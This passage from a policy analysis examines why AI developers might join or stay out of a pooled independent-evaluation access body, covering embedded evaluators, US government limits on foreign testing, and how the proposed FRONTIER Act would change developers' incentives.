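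Fear of exclusion is the motive that best fits Cohere. In September, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris call, which includes independent testing and was open to others. It had also supplied a model to the DEF CON contest in 2023. Cohere would have had little reason to do either if it simply wanted to avoid scrutiny.

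David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, makes a related complaint that Amodei's proposals for new laws impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small developers cannot. Developer E in the earlier comparison of dues has the same problem, because connecting to the access body cost it far more than the dues. The Standards Authority might spare small developers this expense by leaving them out of its first evaluations. But if hospitals and banks came to expect its approval, the exempt developers could struggle to sell to them. Gomez's objection would be easier to meet in an access body that helped pay for connections and gave its members no vote on research.

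Mistral is harder to judge, because its signature on the Paris call is almost the only evidence. As a French company, it had obvious reasons to sign a declaration that the French president organised. The lack of an invitation is enough to explain its absence from a plan by three American rivals.

Chinese developers of open-weight models have even less reason to expect one. Hassabis proposed a body led by the United States, and Amodei wants to stop shipments of advanced chips to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. The American developers also use the Forum to detect Chinese companies that copy their models. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, plans a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese ones on shared tests, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Even without such a law, researchers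 can download many Chinese models and study them without the developers' help, so their absence matters less than Google's or OpenAI's would.

Free-riding does not explain any of these absences well, but it has hardly been tested, because no access body has yet charged developers. Amazon may be the most likely free-rider, because it belongs to the Forum, owns a stake in Anthropic and has no reported part in any of the three initiatives, though the lack of an invitation would explain its absence equally well. An access body could begin to distinguish these explanations by publishing its terms and price and inviting every qualified developer. A company that had feared exclusion or been overlooked should then join, while one that praised the body but did not pay would probably be free-riding.

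### Evaluators inside each company

Meanwhile, some developers are independently opening up to outside evaluators. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that outside evaluators have permanent access to each developer. By the end of November, Anthropic was already working with evaluators inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). InfoCom reported earlier that Sam Altman said OpenAI also intends to place outside evaluators in its development teams.

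These pledges could make a pooled scheme cheaper, because a company could reuse the secure systems and contracts it had set up for its own evaluators. But the company would also have less need for the access body's private reports. Suppose embedded evaluators reduce the cost of contributing in the worked example from 1 to 0.7, and reduce the value of the private report from 0.2 to zero. A developer's gain from staying out would then fall only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4, and the stable coalition would still have three members.

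Embedding evaluators in companies could also leave an access body short of specialists. A specialist who spends a year inside Anthropic is not available to help university teams with five companies' models. Embedded evaluators may find problems that no visitor would, because they can watch how a company trains a model and makes decisions, while outside researchers bring questions that neither the company nor its evaluators have thought of. The two could work together if embedded evaluators confirmed that researchers had been given the model the company really used, which an access body would struggle to check from outside.

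Amodei does not want to rely on pledges. He argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) instead sets out principles for legislation, including evaluators with "employee-like access" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

A government can also end access that a developer wants to give. The White House reportedly asked companies including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold models from the British institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The US government reversed its position after a British minister lobbied against the ban, according to a Telegraph report that Coates cites. An access body with foreign researchers could lose every American member's model at once this way, so it would need US government support even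 if it took no public money.

### How the FRONTIER Act would change the choice

A law could strengthen or weaken developers' reasons to join. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. OpenAI reportedly supports the bill.

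The decision to join depends largely on whether an access body's research would count towards that review. Suppose the review costs a developer 0.6, like the hypothetical legal duty in the worked example. If membership of the access body replaces the whole review, joining is the better choice. If membership replaced only half, the developer would still gain 0.2 by staying out. If it replaced none, and the verifier's report gave the developer all the information that the body's private report would have, the gain from staying out would rise from the original 0.5 to 0.7. The Act could therefore extend outside checking to every frontier developer and leave the access body with fewer members.

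The verification organisations would not replace researchers, because Saxena's list of the bill's duties includes no right for a university team to bring its own question. If developers could choose and pay their own verifier, strict verifiers might also lose business to lenient ones. Anthropic's random assignment would reduce this problem. Congress could help researchers directly by letting a developer meet part of its duty through projects chosen by an independent board. The developer would then save money by supplying the model, and the board could refuse to count a project if access came too late or with too many restrictions.

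The bill may change before Congress votes on it. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it after the November elections and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Senators were working on a different approach that would let the commerce secretary order safety tests before a model's release. Developers could comply by using the government's own testing centre, without giving independent researchers access to their models.
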